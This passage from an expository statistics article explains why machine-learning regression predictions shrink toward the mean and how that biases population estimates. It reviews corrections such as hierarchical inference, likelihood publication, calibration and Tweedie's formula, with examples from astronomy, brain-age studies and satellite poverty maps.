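Dividing by p₀ removes the prior behind the draws, and f_α replaces it. The draws must cover every label to which f_α might give high probability, so Hogg and colleagues prefer a broad p₀. If p₀ differs greatly from f_α, a few draws carry most of the weight and the result is noisy.

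They developed the method for the eccentricities of planets' orbits, which run from 0 for a circle towards 1 for a very elongated ellipse. Eccentricities can't be negative, so noise tends to make a circular orbit look elongated, and maximum-likelihood estimates are too high on average. A histogram of these estimates has the wrong mean and spread, and adding more stars doesn't correct them. *No strong associations between eccentricity and orbital architecture in Kepler compact multis* (2026) fits the eccentricities of 1,646 planets this way and calls the approach "rapidly becoming the standard method".

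The method can also recover a trend. In the Gaussian example, let f_α be a Gaussian whose mean varies linearly with radius. The readings at any one radius have a variance of 6, of which noise accounts for 2. The fit gives the correct slope of −1 and the correct variance of 4 at each radius. With 100,000 stars and a known noise level, the slope has a standard error of 0.002, and no star in the survey needs a label.

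This precision depends on already knowing how readings relate to age. If the analyst has to learn that relation from 6,144 stars with exact ages, the standard error rises to about 0.004, the same as cross-fitted PPI achieves with those stars. So hierarchical inference has little advantage in precision when the labelled stars are a random sample of the survey. It is more useful when they aren't, or when the likelihood is known from physics.

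### Galaxy redshifts and the prior nobody recorded

Cosmologists face this problem with redshift, the stretching of a galaxy's light by the expansion of the universe, which they use to infer distance. Measuring redshift accurately requires a spectrum, so for most galaxies they estimate it from brightness in a few filters and record a posterior for each galaxy. To find the distribution of redshifts in a survey, many teams average these posteriors, which they call stacking. The first-year lensing analysis of the Rubin Observatory's survey requires the mean redshift z of each group of galaxies to be known to within 0.002 × (1 + z) (Thorp, Alsing and colleagues, 2024, *pop-cosmos*).

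Malz and Hogg (2020), in *How to obtain the redshift distribution from probabilistic redshift estimates*, compared stacking with hierarchical inference on 10,000 simulated galaxies. They measured error as the information lost when the estimated distribution replaces the true one. In one test, the posteriors contained a prior that favoured low redshifts, imitating a training set of nearby, bright galaxies, and stacking lost over 1,000 times as much information as the hierarchical method.

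The hierarchical method also gave a strongly biased result when Malz and Hogg used it to divide out a flat prior but the actual prior wasn't flat. The prior behind a machine-learned posterior can be hard to find, because some training galaxies may influence the outputs more than others, and how much each one does may depend on the random start of training. Malz and Hogg therefore urge teams to publish likelihoods, or at least posteriors with a known prior.

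The problem is easier when researchers simulate their own training data, because they choose the prior. *Lens Modeling of STRIDES Strongly Lensed Quasars using Neural Posterior Estimation* describes a neural network that produced posteriors for 14 gravitational lenses. A hierarchical fit then combined these posteriors to estimate the population's mean density slope as 2.13 ± 0.06, allowing for a difference between the training lenses and the real ones.

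The test with the low-redshift prior is an example of distribution shift, because the prior differs from the survey's true distribution. When the distributions match, stacking works better than its critics suggest. In *How not to obtain the redshift distribution from probabilistic redshift estimates*, Malz (2021) concludes that stacking recovers the truth only with perfect data or a perfect prior, and proves the perfect-prior case for data that carry no information. The result also holds for informative data, because averaging p(y | x) over the population's features gives p(y) exactly when the prior is the true distribution.

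In the Gaussian example, stacking exact posteriors over the whole population therefore gives the correct standard deviation, 4.51, and the correct fraction of stars older than 12, 15.5%. A histogram of single predictions gave 4.30 and 13.6%. Stacking is also correct within groups defined by the features, such as galaxies sorted by colour.

Stacking posteriors fails when the grouping variable adds information about the label. At r = 0.5, the stacked posteriors have a mean of 12.92, the same as the predictions, while the true mean is 13.5. They also overstate the spread more than the predictions do. The standard deviation at a single radius is 2.61 for the stack, 2.23 for the predictions and 2.00 for the true ages. So publishing a full posterior for each object, without its prior, corrects totals for the whole population but not trends.

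### Leaving out the single objects

If only the population matters, an analyst can avoid estimating anything for individual objects. Li, Melchior and colleagues (2023), in *PopSED*, do this for galaxies:

1. Start with a flat distribution over properties such as mass, redshift and star-formation history. A normalizing flow, a neural network that can represent distributions of almost any shape, stores it.
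2. Draw many imaginary galaxies from the distribution.
3. Use a physical model to calculate each one's brightness in five filters, and add realistic noise.
4. Compare the imaginary galaxies' brightnesses with the observed ones, using the Wasserstein distance. This measures how much work it would take to move one cloud of points onto the other.
5. Adjust the flow to reduce the distance, and repeat.

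On 100,863 simulated galaxies, Li and colleagues recovered the distributions of mass, redshift and star formation accurately. The distributions of age and chemical composition varied considerably between training runs because the five brightnesses contain little information about them. Fitting the population directly avoids counting the prior repeatedly, but it can't recover information that the features don't contain.

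A fitted population can also improve estimates for single objects. Thorp and colleagues used a similarly fitted galaxy population as the prior for 292,300 individual galaxies. For about 12,000 galaxies with redshifts measured from spectra, the resulting estimates had almost no average bias. These estimates are still posteriors, so averaging them over a new grouping can again give a biased result.

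According to Hogg's blog post, the astrophysicist Gaby Contardo suggested a remedy that keeps ordinary regression. A team that wants the mean age of a collection of stars would train the model on sets of N stars, with each set labelled with its mean age. The model would then take a new set and estimate its mean age.

Whether this works depends on how the team forms the training sets. If it draws the stars of each set at random from the training population, the best prediction for a set is exactly the average of the best predictions for its members, and the prediction for the old cluster is still 9.73. If each set contains 25 stars of one age, the best prediction for the cluster is 9.99, as in the table. To measure a trend with radius, each set should contain stars from one radius. With 25 stars per set, the error at r = 0.5 then falls from 0.58 to about 0.03. The team must know the radius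 of every training star to do this, and 4,096 labelled stars make only 163 separate sets of 25.

### Scoring models on the population

Contardo's proposal changes the quantity used to score the model during training. Survey statisticians have raised the same issue about choosing between models. A *Survey Statistics* blog post discusses multilevel regression and poststratification, in which analysts predict the average answer for each type of person and weight the types by their share of the population. The post cites Swen Kuh and colleagues, who warned in 2023 that models may rank differently by loss per individual than by loss for the population.

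In the two-age example, the predictor with the lower average squared error (5.76 against 16) gets the old cluster's mean age wrong, while the other predictor gets it exactly right.

Scoring models on the population is difficult because nobody knows the true population value. According to the post, Lauren Kennedy and colleagues proposed in 2024 to use the average answers of sampled people of each type instead, with cross-validation so that the model isn't tested on the same answers it was fitted to. This requires several respondents of every type, which is hard to achieve when types are defined by many characteristics.

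The choice of output to score also matters. *Improving Posterior Inference of Galaxy Properties with Image-Based Conditional Flow Matching* (2025) scores two models on single galaxies and on the population, and the model that uses images does better on both. The population score compares the distribution of true values with the distribution of posterior means. But posterior means vary less than true values even when every posterior is correct, so a perfect model would not get a perfect population score. Comparing the true values with random draws from the posteriors would avoid this.

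### Confidence sets that don't depend on the prior

Some users need a statement about a single star that is reliable for any kind of star. An ordinary 90% posterior interval contains the truth for 90% of objects on average over the training population, but this fraction varies with the true value. In the Gaussian example, the interval contains the true age for about 92% of stars aged 7 and 88% of stars aged 14.

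*Trustworthy scientific inference for inverse problems with generative models* (Carzon, Masserano and colleagues, 2025) corrects this with a second set of labelled objects, used for calibration. An ordinary posterior set includes every label whose posterior density exceeds one fixed cut-off. Carzon and colleagues let the cut-off vary with the label. For each label, they use the calibration objects to learn how low the posterior density at the true label tends to fall, and set the cut-off so that the density exceeds it for 90% of objects with that label. A label that is rare in the training data gets a lower cut-off, so the prior is less likely to exclude it.

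They tested the method on real stars, estimating temperature, surface gravity and metal content from 110 numbers that summarise each star's low-resolution spectrum. When the training and target stars had the same distribution, ordinary 90% sets were correct on average but too small for kinds of star that were rare in the training data. This is direct evidence from real spectra that this error can occur even when the distributions match. In a second test, the training stars were mostly giants and the targets mostly smaller stars like the Sun. Ordinary 90% sets almost never contained the true values for Sun-like stars. After calibration on data that included such stars, the sets reached 90% coverage in both tests, though they were larger for under-represented stars in the second.

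The guarantee holds for every true value, so it also holds for any group of stars, provided that group membership doesn't change the spectra of stars with given labels. About 90% of the sets for stars in an old cluster would contain the true values. But the sets don't give the cluster's mean age, and averaging their midpoints could reintroduce bias.

### When the likelihood is wrong

These methods assume that the likelihood is correct, rather than that the training population is representative. To measure a trend, the likelihood must also be the same in every group. The interstellar dust in the earlier example breaks this condition. A likelihood that ignores the dust gives a false age difference of 2 between the two halves of the sky, slightly larger than the 1.8 from ordinary predictions. PPI would remove the error by using labelled stars in each half to measure it.

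Errors in physical models can be large. Li and colleagues applied PopSED to 83,692 real galaxies and found stellar masses 0.35 dex higher on average than those in an existing catalogue, a factor of about 2.2. They attributed the gap to different models of how stars produce a galaxy's light, and added 0.35 dex to the catalogue's masses before comparing the shapes of the two distributions. The brightnesses simulated from their fitted population matched the observed ones well, apart from a small difference in one colour, but this didn't show which masses were right. Cooray's 2026 conference abstract, *Optimal Inference of Galaxy Properties from SEDs*, puts the uncertainty from modelling assumptions at up to about 0.3 dex, or a factor of two, in stellar masses and star-formation rates. In the Gaussian example, shrinkage changed the mean age in the innermost bin by only 4%, so replacing a regression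 with a doubtful physical model could make an estimate much worse.

### Computing time and questions fixed in advance

Li and colleagues report that calculating a full posterior for one galaxy with a traditional physical model takes about 20 hours on one processor, so 100,000 galaxies would take some 230 processor-years. Each PopSED training run takes about 40 minutes on a graphics processor, and the team combined 30 runs for the real galaxies. Thorp and colleagues cut the time per galaxy to about 15 seconds on a graphics processor, but their 292,300 galaxies still require roughly 50 days of processor time.

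A direct population fit describes only the variables included in it. A fitted distribution of mass and redshift can't show how mass depends on a galaxy's surroundings unless the team refits it with surroundings included. Contardo's proposal has the same limit, since the training sets have to resemble the collections users will apply it to.

A catalogue of likelihoods lets users choose f_α and the grouping variable later, but it is much larger than a list of best labels. Storing a likelihood at 100 values of one label takes 100 numbers per star, and a full grid for The Cannon's six labels would take 100⁶, or a trillion. Posterior draws are far more compact, and users can divide out the prior if the publisher releases it with them.

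## Does more data or a better model remove the bias?

Teams whose predictions fall too close to the average usually try more labels or a larger network before they consider publishing likelihoods, and sometimes this works. Predictions shrink toward the average partly because the features leave the label uncertain, which more training data cannot change. They also shrink because of regularisation, which stops a model from following its training examples too closely. Models need less regularisation as the training set grows, so this part of the shrinkage can fade. The two parts look the same on a plot of predictions against true values.

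### Noise in a single feature

*Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values* (Ting, 2025) derives the effect of noisy features on a straight-line model. Suppose a label is exactly proportional to a feature, y = βx, where x and y are deviations from their averages, but the model is given only a noisy measurement of x. Let σ_range be the standard deviation of the true feature across the population, and σ_x that of the measurement error.

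Least squares sets the slope to the covariance of the measured feature and the label, divided by the variance of the measured feature. The noise is unrelated to the label, so the covariance is βσ_range², as it would be without noise. But the noise spreads the measurements out, which raises their variance from σ_range² to σ_range² + σ_x². The fitted slope is therefore

βσ_range² / (σ_range² + σ_x²) = λβ, with λ = 1 / (1 + (σ_x/σ_range)²).

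Among objects that share a true value the noise averages out, so their mean prediction is λ times their true label.

In a stellar spectrum, the feature might be the brightness at one wavelength, scaled so that the typical value is 1. A signal-to-noise ratio of 100 then means a measurement error of 0.01. Ting takes the true spread to be 0.1, because brightness at a given wavelength varies by at most about 10% between stars. Ting later notes that 10% is closer to the full range than to the standard deviation. If brightness varies evenly over a range of 0.1, its standard deviation is 0.1/√12, or about 0.029, and the shrinkage is much stronger.

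| Signal-to-noise ratio | σ_x | λ if σ_range = 0.1 | λ if σ_range = 0.029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| 30 | 0.033 | 0.90 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.08 |

A ratio of 100 is typical of APOGEE, a high-resolution survey, while distant stars in the larger surveys LAMOST and DESI often have a ratio near 10.

### Why more labels leave λ unchanged

The formula for λ doesn't contain the number of training objects. In Ting's simulations with five features, the average slope of predictions against true values settled at about 0.80, 0.90 and 0.96 when the spread of true values was two, three and five times the measurement error, respectively. With larger training sets, the slope varied less between runs, but its average remained at the same shrunken value.

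Better labels don't remove the bias either. Errors in the training labels push some points up and others down at every value of the measured feature, so they cancel in the fitted line. The bias comes from errors in the feature, which move points sideways and flatten the line.

To test whether a shortage of extreme objects causes the bias, Ting spread the true values evenly and made the labels exact. The slope was still 0.5 when the measurement error was as large as the spread of the true values. Even in this sample, a very high reading is more likely to come from a lower value that noise raised than from a higher value that noise lowered, because the sample has few higher values.

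Ting's derivation assumes that the true features determine the label. Predictions also shrink when the features are measured exactly but don't fully determine it. Suppose y = x + s, where the model is given x exactly but not s. The fitted slope on x is correct, but objects with high labels tend to have high s, so their predictions are too low on average, shrunk toward the mean by the factor Var(x) / (Var(x) + Var(s)). A perfect brain scanner would not remove this bias, because people of the same age have different brains.

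In both cases λ describes the bias at a given true value, and the shrunken predictor can still be the best one for individual objects. With a noisy reading, using the true slope β instead of λβ would increase the average squared error by a factor of 1/λ, which is 2 when λ is 0.5. Ting calls the effect a fundamental limitation of data-driven models, but shrinking the estimate is the correct way to use a noisy reading when estimating one star's metal content.

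### More features and more flexible models

Adding features helps only if they repeat one another's information. When each feature contributes its own separate part of the label, noise shrinks every part, and λ is the same for 100 features as for one. When p features all respond equally to the same underlying quantity, the model can average them, which divides the noise variance by p:

λ = 1 / (1 + σ_x² / (p σ_range²)).

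Spectra are closer to this favourable case, since a change in a star's metal content alters the spectrum at many wavelengths. Ting tested this on simulated APOGEE-like spectra with exact labels, using 1,000 for training and 1,000 for validation. With the ten most sensitive wavelengths, λ was 0.99 at a signal-to-noise ratio of 100 and 0.63 at a ratio of 10. Using 100 wavelengths raised these values to 0.998 and 0.85. For an element with only one strong line, such as potassium, λ was 0.72 at a ratio of 30.

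Those stars all had the same temperature. When Ting also let temperature vary by up to 500 degrees either way, λ for 100 wavelengths at the highest signal-to-noise ratio fell from 0.998 to 0.97, and at 2,000 degrees either way it fell to 0.81. Temperature changes many of the same spectral lines as metal content, so differences in those lines no longer reflect metal content alone. Some of the drop in λ at 2,000 degrees may come from fitting a linear model to curved relations, and a more flexible model could recover that part.

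A more flexible model doesn't remove the effect of noise. In *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II*, Ting trained a neural network with over 4,000 parameters on 1,000 noisy examples of the relation y = 2x. When the true spread was 0.3, 1 and 3 times the measurement error, the network's predictions had slopes of about 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, the same as a straight-line fit. Changing the strength of weight decay, which penalises large parameters, made no difference.

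Ting's proposed remedy, LatentNN, changes what the network learns by estimating each training object's true feature together with the network's parameters. The fit keeps the estimated features close to the measured ones and the predicted labels close to the observed ones, weighting the two according to the known measurement errors. For a straight line, this method recovers β instead of λβ. It reduces shrinkage most reliably when the measurement error is less than about half the true spread. But it adds no information about a new object, so applying the recovered β to a new noisy reading causes the same loss of accuracy for individual stars.

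### Shrinkage from regularisation

Ridge regression, a straight-line fit with a penalty on steep slopes, shows how regularisation produces shrinkage that more data can reduce. For one feature, its slope is

Σxy / (Σx² + K),

where K sets the strength of the penalty. Both sums grow with the number of training objects and K does not, so the penalty matters less and less. The table gives the approximate slope of predictions on true labels when the true feature has a variance of 1, β is 1 and K is 100.

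| Training objects | No measurement error | Error one-third of true spread | Error equal to true spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| 10,000 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

A slope of about 0.5 can therefore result from a small training set, even if the features are excellent, or from poor features, even if the training set is huge.

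A small training set makes the slope of an ordinary least-squares fit erratic, but doesn't by itself shrink it. Practitioners steady the slope with regularisation, which does shrink it. Some methods regularise less visibly. A random forest, for example, averages the labels of training objects that resemble the new one. With few training objects, this average covers a wide range of labels, and for an object with an extreme label, nearly all the other labels lie on one side of its own.

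In *A Systematic Bias of Machine Learning Regression Models and Its Correction*, Lee and Chen (2024) compared four common methods on simulated data. Lasso is a linear regression that penalises large coefficients, and kernel ridge regression extends ridge regression to curved relationships. Random forests and XGBoost both combine many decision trees. Lee and Chen trained each method on 100 objects and used it to predict another 100 from the same process, repeating this 100 times. The slope error is 1 minus the slope of predictions on true labels, so zero means no shrinkage.

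| Method | Linear relation | First curved relation | Second curved relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel ridge | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Lasso | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| XGBoost | 0.68 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Random forest | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.52 |

All four methods used the same features, so the differences between them come from the methods. On the linear relation, the random forest shrank its predictions far more than kernel ridge did and was also less accurate, with a typical error of 0.66 against 0.54. The extra shrinkage was therefore not needed for accuracy, and a different model or more data could have reduced it.

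Some of the shrinkage would remain with any method. In another of Lee and Chen's simulations, the label was the sum of 200 features, each with variance 1 and coefficient 0.1, plus noise of variance 1. The features account for 2 of the 3 units of variance, so even predictions made with the exact coefficients would have a slope of 2/3. Lee and Chen treat any slope below 1 as a bias to correct, so their slope errors mix avoidable shrinkage with shrinkage that no method could avoid using the same features.

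### Brain age

Neuroscientists have studied this problem for years because it affects the brain-age gap, the difference between a person's predicted and actual age. They train a model to predict healthy people's ages from brain scans, then interpret the gap as a sign of how well a person's brain has aged. In an example from *Disentangling Neurodegeneration with Brain Age Gap Prediction Models* (2025), a 60-year-old with a predicted age of 70 has a gap of +10 years. Shrinkage gives young people positive gaps and old people negative ones, whatever the state of their brains.

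Lee and Chen used scans from UK Biobank, a large British health study, covering 36,856 people aged 45 to 82. The features were 39 measurements of white matter, the tissue that connects brain regions. In each of 100 repetitions, they drew 500 people at random for training and another 500 for testing, so distribution shift can't explain the results. Lee and Chen designed the modified methods in the last two rows of the table to prevent shrinkage. The overall error is the root mean squared error.

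| Method | Slope | Overall error (years) | Mean error, youngest quarter | Mean error, oldest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel ridge | 0.33 | 6.1 | +7.3 | −6.3 |
| Lasso | 0.29 | 6.2 | +7.7 | −6.7 |
| XGBoost | 0.37 | 6.6 | +6.4 | −6.4 |
| Random forest | 0.33 | 6.1 | +7.1 | −6.5 |
| Constrained kernel ridge | 0.93 | 10.8 | +1.5 | +0.1 |
| Constrained lasso | 0.86 | 9.8 | +2.0 | −0.9 |

The ordinary methods overestimated the ages of the youngest quarter by six to eight years and underestimated those of the oldest quarter by more than six years, so the estimates missed much of the real age difference between the two groups.

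Lee and Chen found less shrinkage in HCP-A, an American study of 662 people aged 36 to 90, where the slopes ranged from 0.50 to 0.58 after training on 300 people. The wider spread of ages could explain this, even if the scans were no more informative. The published figures imply that ages had a standard deviation of about 14 years in HCP-A and about 7.6 in UK Biobank. If the lasso's shrinkage came entirely from uncertainty in the features, an unshrunk age estimate would have a typical error of about 12 years in both studies. Because λ depends on σ_range as well as on the noise, the same measurements produce more shrinkage in a population with a narrower range of ages, so a slope from one population can't be applied to another.

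### The price of forcing the slope to 1

The constrained methods work by adding two conditions to the usual fit:

1. Divide the training people into those younger and those older than the average.
2. Fit the model as usual, but only allow solutions in which the average prediction in each half equals the average true age in that half.

This rules out a model that pulls both halves towards the middle. The conditions apply only to the training data, and some bias can reappear in predictions for new people. In HCP-A, predictions for the youngest quarter were still 3.8 years too high.

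The constrained methods are much less accurate overall. In UK Biobank, the error rose from about 6 years to about 10 or 11. Lee and Chen say the difference isn't critical given the improvement at the extremes, but the standard deviation of age was 7.6 years, so predicting the average age for everyone would have been more accurate than either constrained method. Stretching the ordinary kernel ridge predictions away from the mean until their slope was 1 would also have given an error of about 10 years, so the constraint seems to have added little beyond a simple rescaling.

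### Larger data sets and newer models

Age models from 2025 and 2026 are often more accurate, but most still shrink their predictions toward the mean age. *Beyond Feature Reliability* (2026) used repeated scans to build a better model for HCP-A, which raised the slope from 0.62 to 0.67 and cut the mean absolute error by 0.33 years to 5.10. *STST-JEPA* (2026), which predicts age from the brain's electrical activity, reports a slope of 0.64 on 8,600 recordings not used in training. In *Age Sensitive Hippocampal Functional Connectivity* (2025), Sun, Dalton and colleagues trained a deep network on three-dimensional brain maps, and it also overestimated the ages of younger people and underestimated those of older people. A linear correction removed this pattern but did not make the predictions more accurate.

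Shrinkage can be mild when the features are informative. The two models in *Brain Age Estimation on T2‐FLAIR Scans for Application to Multiple Sclerosis* had mean absolute errors of only 2.81 and 2.84 years. Their brain-age gaps still fell with age (correlations of −0.24 and −0.34), but correcting this raised the errors by less than 0.1 years.

*Age- and sex-divergent neurodevelopmental patterns revealed through structural magnetic resonance imaging features*, a study of people aged 7 to 20, reports a slope of 0.77 and an R² of 0.76. These should match in a calibrated model, so this model shrank its predictions about as much as their accuracy justified. The study also reports that a bias correction made the predictions more accurate, raising their correlation with age from 0.87 to 0.92. Rescaling predictions along a straight line can't change a correlation, so the correction must have used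 other information, almost certainly the participants' actual ages.

*Multimodal predictors of disability progression and processing speed decline* gives the formula for a correction of this kind, which includes each person's true age. That is acceptable for studying brain-age gaps, because the ages are known. An astronomer has no true age to put into such a formula, so the improved accuracy is irrelevant to most uses of predicted labels. The study's team trained its model on 58,317 healthy people and resampled them to reduce the effect of an uneven age distribution, but still needed the correction. This fits Ting's argument that large, better-balanced samples don't remove shrinkage. However, the model was fairly simple and its features were averages over brain regions, so a richer model might have needed less correction.

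Evidence from even larger data sets is harder to interpret. Athar, Koner and colleagues (2026), in *Facial Age Estimation for Age Fraud Detection in National ID Systems*, trained a network on 1.45 million photographs from India's identity system. The network estimated ages below 60 for 21.4% of people registered as 60 or older, but ages above 60 for only 2.6% of younger people. Shrinkage would produce this imbalance, but so would the groups' different age ranges, because everyone in the older group was between 60 and 75, close to the threshold, while many in the younger group were decades below it.

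### Both causes in one set of stellar spectra

Ting and Saad (2026), in *Armillary*, varied the number of training stars and the noise separately, so the effect of each on the bias can be seen. Their method links each star to the stars with the most similar spectra, without using any labels. It then spreads the known labels of a few training stars along the links, so that each star's label is close to a weighted average of its neighbours'.

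One of the labels was the abundance of alpha elements, such as oxygen and magnesium, relative to other metals. Stars in the disc of the Milky Way form two groups, one richer in these elements than the other. If the predictions shrink enough toward the mean, the two groups merge in the catalogue.

That happened in the DESI survey when Ting and Saad used few training stars. Predictions were too low for stars in the rich group and too high for those in the poor group, and this compression decreased as the training set grew. Ting and Saad then added artificial noise to the same spectra and repeated the analysis with the same training stars.

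| Signal-to-noise ratio | When the two groups appear |
|---|---|
| About 100 | From about 512 training stars |
| About 80 | From 512, but less distinct |
| About 60 | Hints at 512, clearer from 2,048 |
| About 40 | A tentative hint at 4,096 |

More labels solved most of the problem at a ratio of 100, but at 40, eight times as many labels recovered only a hint of the structure. With 1,024 training stars, lowering the ratio from 100 to 20 raised the typical error in this abundance for giant stars from 0.032 to 0.069 on a logarithmic scale.

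The experiment doesn't measure λ. Ting and Saad judged the compression from plots, and they chose training stars in a way that favoured rare types, so the training set wasn't a simple random sample. Chance also affected the smallest training sets. One APOGEE set of 32 stars happened to include no metal-poor giants from the alpha-poor group, so stars of that kind got labels from the wrong group. With the same 32 stars, the hottest stars (above 6,000 K) had a median estimated temperature of 5,850 K, because stars at the edge of the sample have neighbours on only one side. More labels can fix both kinds of error.

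### Telling the causes apart with a learning curve

A team can find out which cause dominates by training the same kind of model on more and more data and tracking its slope:

1. Set aside a random test set with accurate labels, and don't use it for training or tuning.
2. Train on random subsets of increasing size, such as 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 objects. Retune the regularisation each time, and repeat with several random draws.
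3. For each model, calculate the slope of predictions on true labels in the test set.
4. Plot the slope against the training size.

If the slope is still rising at the largest training set size, more labels should reduce the shrinkage. If it has levelled off below 1, more labels of the same kind won't help much. The model might still be the cause, since a straight line fitted to a curved relation also levels off. If a more flexible model levels off at the same slope, as Ting's neural network and straight-line fit did, the features are the likely cause, and the team needs better measurements. Averaging two independent measurements of each object would raise a λ of 0.5 to 0.67, and averaging four would raise it to 0.8.

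The test set doesn't have to be very large. With 500 test objects and an R² of 0.36, the slope has a standard error of about 0.02. But the test set must be separate from the training data. In Lee and Chen's simulations, XGBoost had a slope error of no more than 0.02 on its training objects and between 0.29 and 0.68 on new ones. Random errors in the test labels also lower the slope, and can make it look as if the features are limiting the estimates even when the features are good.

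It also helps to check the reverse slope at each size, by regressing true labels on predictions. This slope is 1 for a calibrated model. A value above 1 means that the predictions have shrunk too much for their accuracy, which suggests too much regularisation, and a value below 1 means that they vary too much. Lee and Chen's figures for UK Biobank imply reverse slopes of about 1.2 for the lasso, 1.1 for kernel ridge and the random forest, and 0.8 for XGBoost. So XGBoost had a slightly better slope on true ages, but its predictions varied too much, and the lasso could have been more accurate with a little less shrinkage.

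All four models were roughly calibrated, so most of the shrinkage in UK Biobank reflected what they couldn't learn about age from 39 measurements and 500 people. Lee and Chen report results for only that training size, so we don't know how much of the uncertainty would have disappeared if they had trained on more of the other 36,000 people.

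## Can shrinkage be undone without new labels? Evidence from poverty maps

Someone who has only a published map of predictions can't retrain the model and may have no labels to check it with. Economists who study aid are often in this position. They want to know whether a new road or a cash grant made villages richer, but household surveys are expensive, so they use maps of wealth that other teams predicted from satellite images. *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data* (Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud, 2025) proposes that the makers of a map correct its shrinkage once, so that later studies can use it without collecting labels.

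Their own labels come from the Demographic and Health Surveys, which the US aid agency USAID coordinated across Africa at a cost of millions of dollars. The researchers think new rounds are unlikely after USAID's funding cuts in 2025. The data cover about 69,000 villages and neighbourhoods in 30 countries, with 20 to 30 households interviewed in each. The label is the average household score on the International Wealth Index, which runs from 0 to 100 and depends on what a household owns. The features are satellite images of the surrounding 6.72 km square.

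Pettersson and colleagues split the villages at random into five parts and tested neural networks on the part left out of training, so there was no distribution shift. The networks had an R² of about 0.75, but their predictions still shrank, with a slope on true wealth of only 0.79.

### How a treatment effect shrinks

Suppose that predicted wealth follows

ŷ = ky + m + noise,

where y is true wealth, m is a constant and k is the shrinkage factor (λ in the stellar examples). The noise averages zero at every level of wealth, in treated and untreated villages alike. The mean prediction for each group is then k times its true mean, plus m. Subtracting one group from the other removes m and leaves kτ, where τ is the true effect.

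With k = 0.6 and m = 16, a programme that raises average wealth from 40 to 45 raises the average prediction from 40 to 43, so a true gain of 5 points appears as 3. Assigning villages to the programme at random doesn't prevent this.

### Corrections that need no labels from the trial

The simplest remedy is linear calibration. Mapmakers set aside some labelled villages, regress predicted wealth on true wealth to estimate k and m, and replace each prediction with (ŷ − m)/k. In the example, this turns 43 back into 45 but, as usual, makes estimates for single villages less precise.

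A single k may not suit the whole map. Pettersson and colleagues therefore adapt Tweedie's formula, a result from the 1950s about noisy measurements. They assume Berkson error, y = ŷ + ε, where ε is Gaussian with variance σ² and unrelated to ŷ. The corrected value is

ỹ = ŷ − σ² × d/dŷ log p(ŷ).

Here p(ŷ) is the density of predictions, or how common each predicted value is on the map. The derivative of its logarithm, called the score, is positive below a peak in the density, zero at the peak and negative above it. Subtracting the score therefore pushes predictions away from the peak, and further when σ² is large. σ² is estimated from the model's errors, and p by smoothing a histogram of the model's predictions.

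The justification has two steps:

1. Tweedie's formula gives the average prediction for villages with true wealth y. It is y plus σ² times the score of the true wealth distribution at y. The second term is the shrinkage.
2. Nobody using the map knows y. But the score of the true distribution at y equals the average score of the predictions among villages with that true wealth. Subtracting σ² times each prediction's own score therefore removes the shrinkage on average.

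If the predictions are Gaussian with mean μ and variance γ², the formula becomes ỹ = μ + (1 + σ²/γ²)(ŷ − μ). With γ² = 60 and σ² = 40, it multiplies each prediction's distance from the mean by 5/3, the same as dividing it by 0.6. So the two corrections differ only when the predictions aren't Gaussian, for example when their distribution has one peak for poor villages and another for towns. The September 2025 draft adds the score term instead of subtracting it, which would shrink predictions further in the version used for the experiments. The published conference version subtracts it and reports the same results.

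Ratledge, Cadamuro and colleagues (2021), in *Using Satellite Imagery and Machine Learning to Estimate the Livelihood Impact*, changed the training instead. They divided villages into fifths by true wealth and penalised the network for average errors within each fifth. In Pettersson and colleagues' version, the network minimises

mean squared error + c × (largest squared average error in any fifth),

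where c sets the strength of the penalty. Like Lee and Chen's constraint for brain ages, this reduces shrinkage at some cost in accuracy.

Ratledge and colleagues used the method to study the spread of Uganda's electricity grid. They predicted village wealth for 2006 to 2016 and compared places that the grid reached in 2011 or 2012 with places still unconnected in 2016. With the penalty, they estimated that electricity raised the wealth index by 0.22 (95% interval 0.08 to 0.37), compared with 0.13 (−0.04 to 0.24) with ordinary squared error. The smaller estimate with squared error is consistent with shrinkage, but the intervals overlap heavily, and no surveyed effect is precise enough to show which estimate is closer to the truth.

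They also had to keep the network from detecting the treatment itself. A network that estimated wealth from night-time lights would rate a newly connected village as richer even if its residents had gained nothing else. They therefore used only daytime images, which were too coarse to show power lines clearly, and left electricity out of the wealth index.

### Simulated trials

Pettersson and colleagues compared these corrections with PPI, which used fresh labels for 10% of the trial. In their simulation, a background variable C raises both a unit's chance of treatment and its outcome. The outcome is Gaussian with mean τ + C for treated units and C for the rest, so τ is the true effect. A neural network with random weights turns each outcome into 100 features, and a second network learns to predict the outcome from them, with an R² of about 0.5. The team estimated the effect from the predictions,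 weighting units by their chance of treatment to remove the influence of C. They repeated this for 51 values of τ between −2 and 2, then regressed the estimates on τ.

| Method | Mean absolute error | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected predictions | 0.48 | 0.535 |
| Ratledge penalty | 0.37 | 0.641 |
| PPI, 10% labelled | 0.19 | 0.985 |
| Linear calibration | 0.05 | 1.008 |
| Tweedie correction | 0.04 | 0.995 |

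The uncorrected slope is close to R², as it should be for a calibrated model. Both of the new corrections restore the effect almost exactly. PPI also has a slope close to 1, but its few labels make it less precise.

The new corrections were bound to do well in this simulation, though, because it meets two conditions they rely on. First, the features depend only on the outcome, so treatment can change a prediction only by changing the outcome. Second, the training population has the same treatment, effect and background variable as the trial, so k is the same in both. The results confirm the algebra, but real trials may not meet either condition.

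### Aid projects in Africa

On the survey data, Pettersson and colleagues first compared predicted and surveyed wealth for regions about the size of a county. The Tweedie correction raised the slope from 0.83 to 0.90 and cut the mean absolute error from 2.67 to 2.39 points. In regions with at least 100 surveyed villages, the corrected slope was 0.99.

They then took projects funded by the World Bank or the Chinese government and grouped them by funder and sector, such as Chinese health projects. For each of the 29 groups, they compared villages in regions that had such a project with villages elsewhere, three to eight years later. They calculated each difference twice, once from surveyed wealth and once from predictions of wealth for villages left out of training.

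| Method | Slope against surveyed differences | Mean absolute error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected predictions | 0.96 | 0.69 |
| Linear calibration | 1.22 | 2.99 |
| Tweedie correction | 1.00 | 0.57 |
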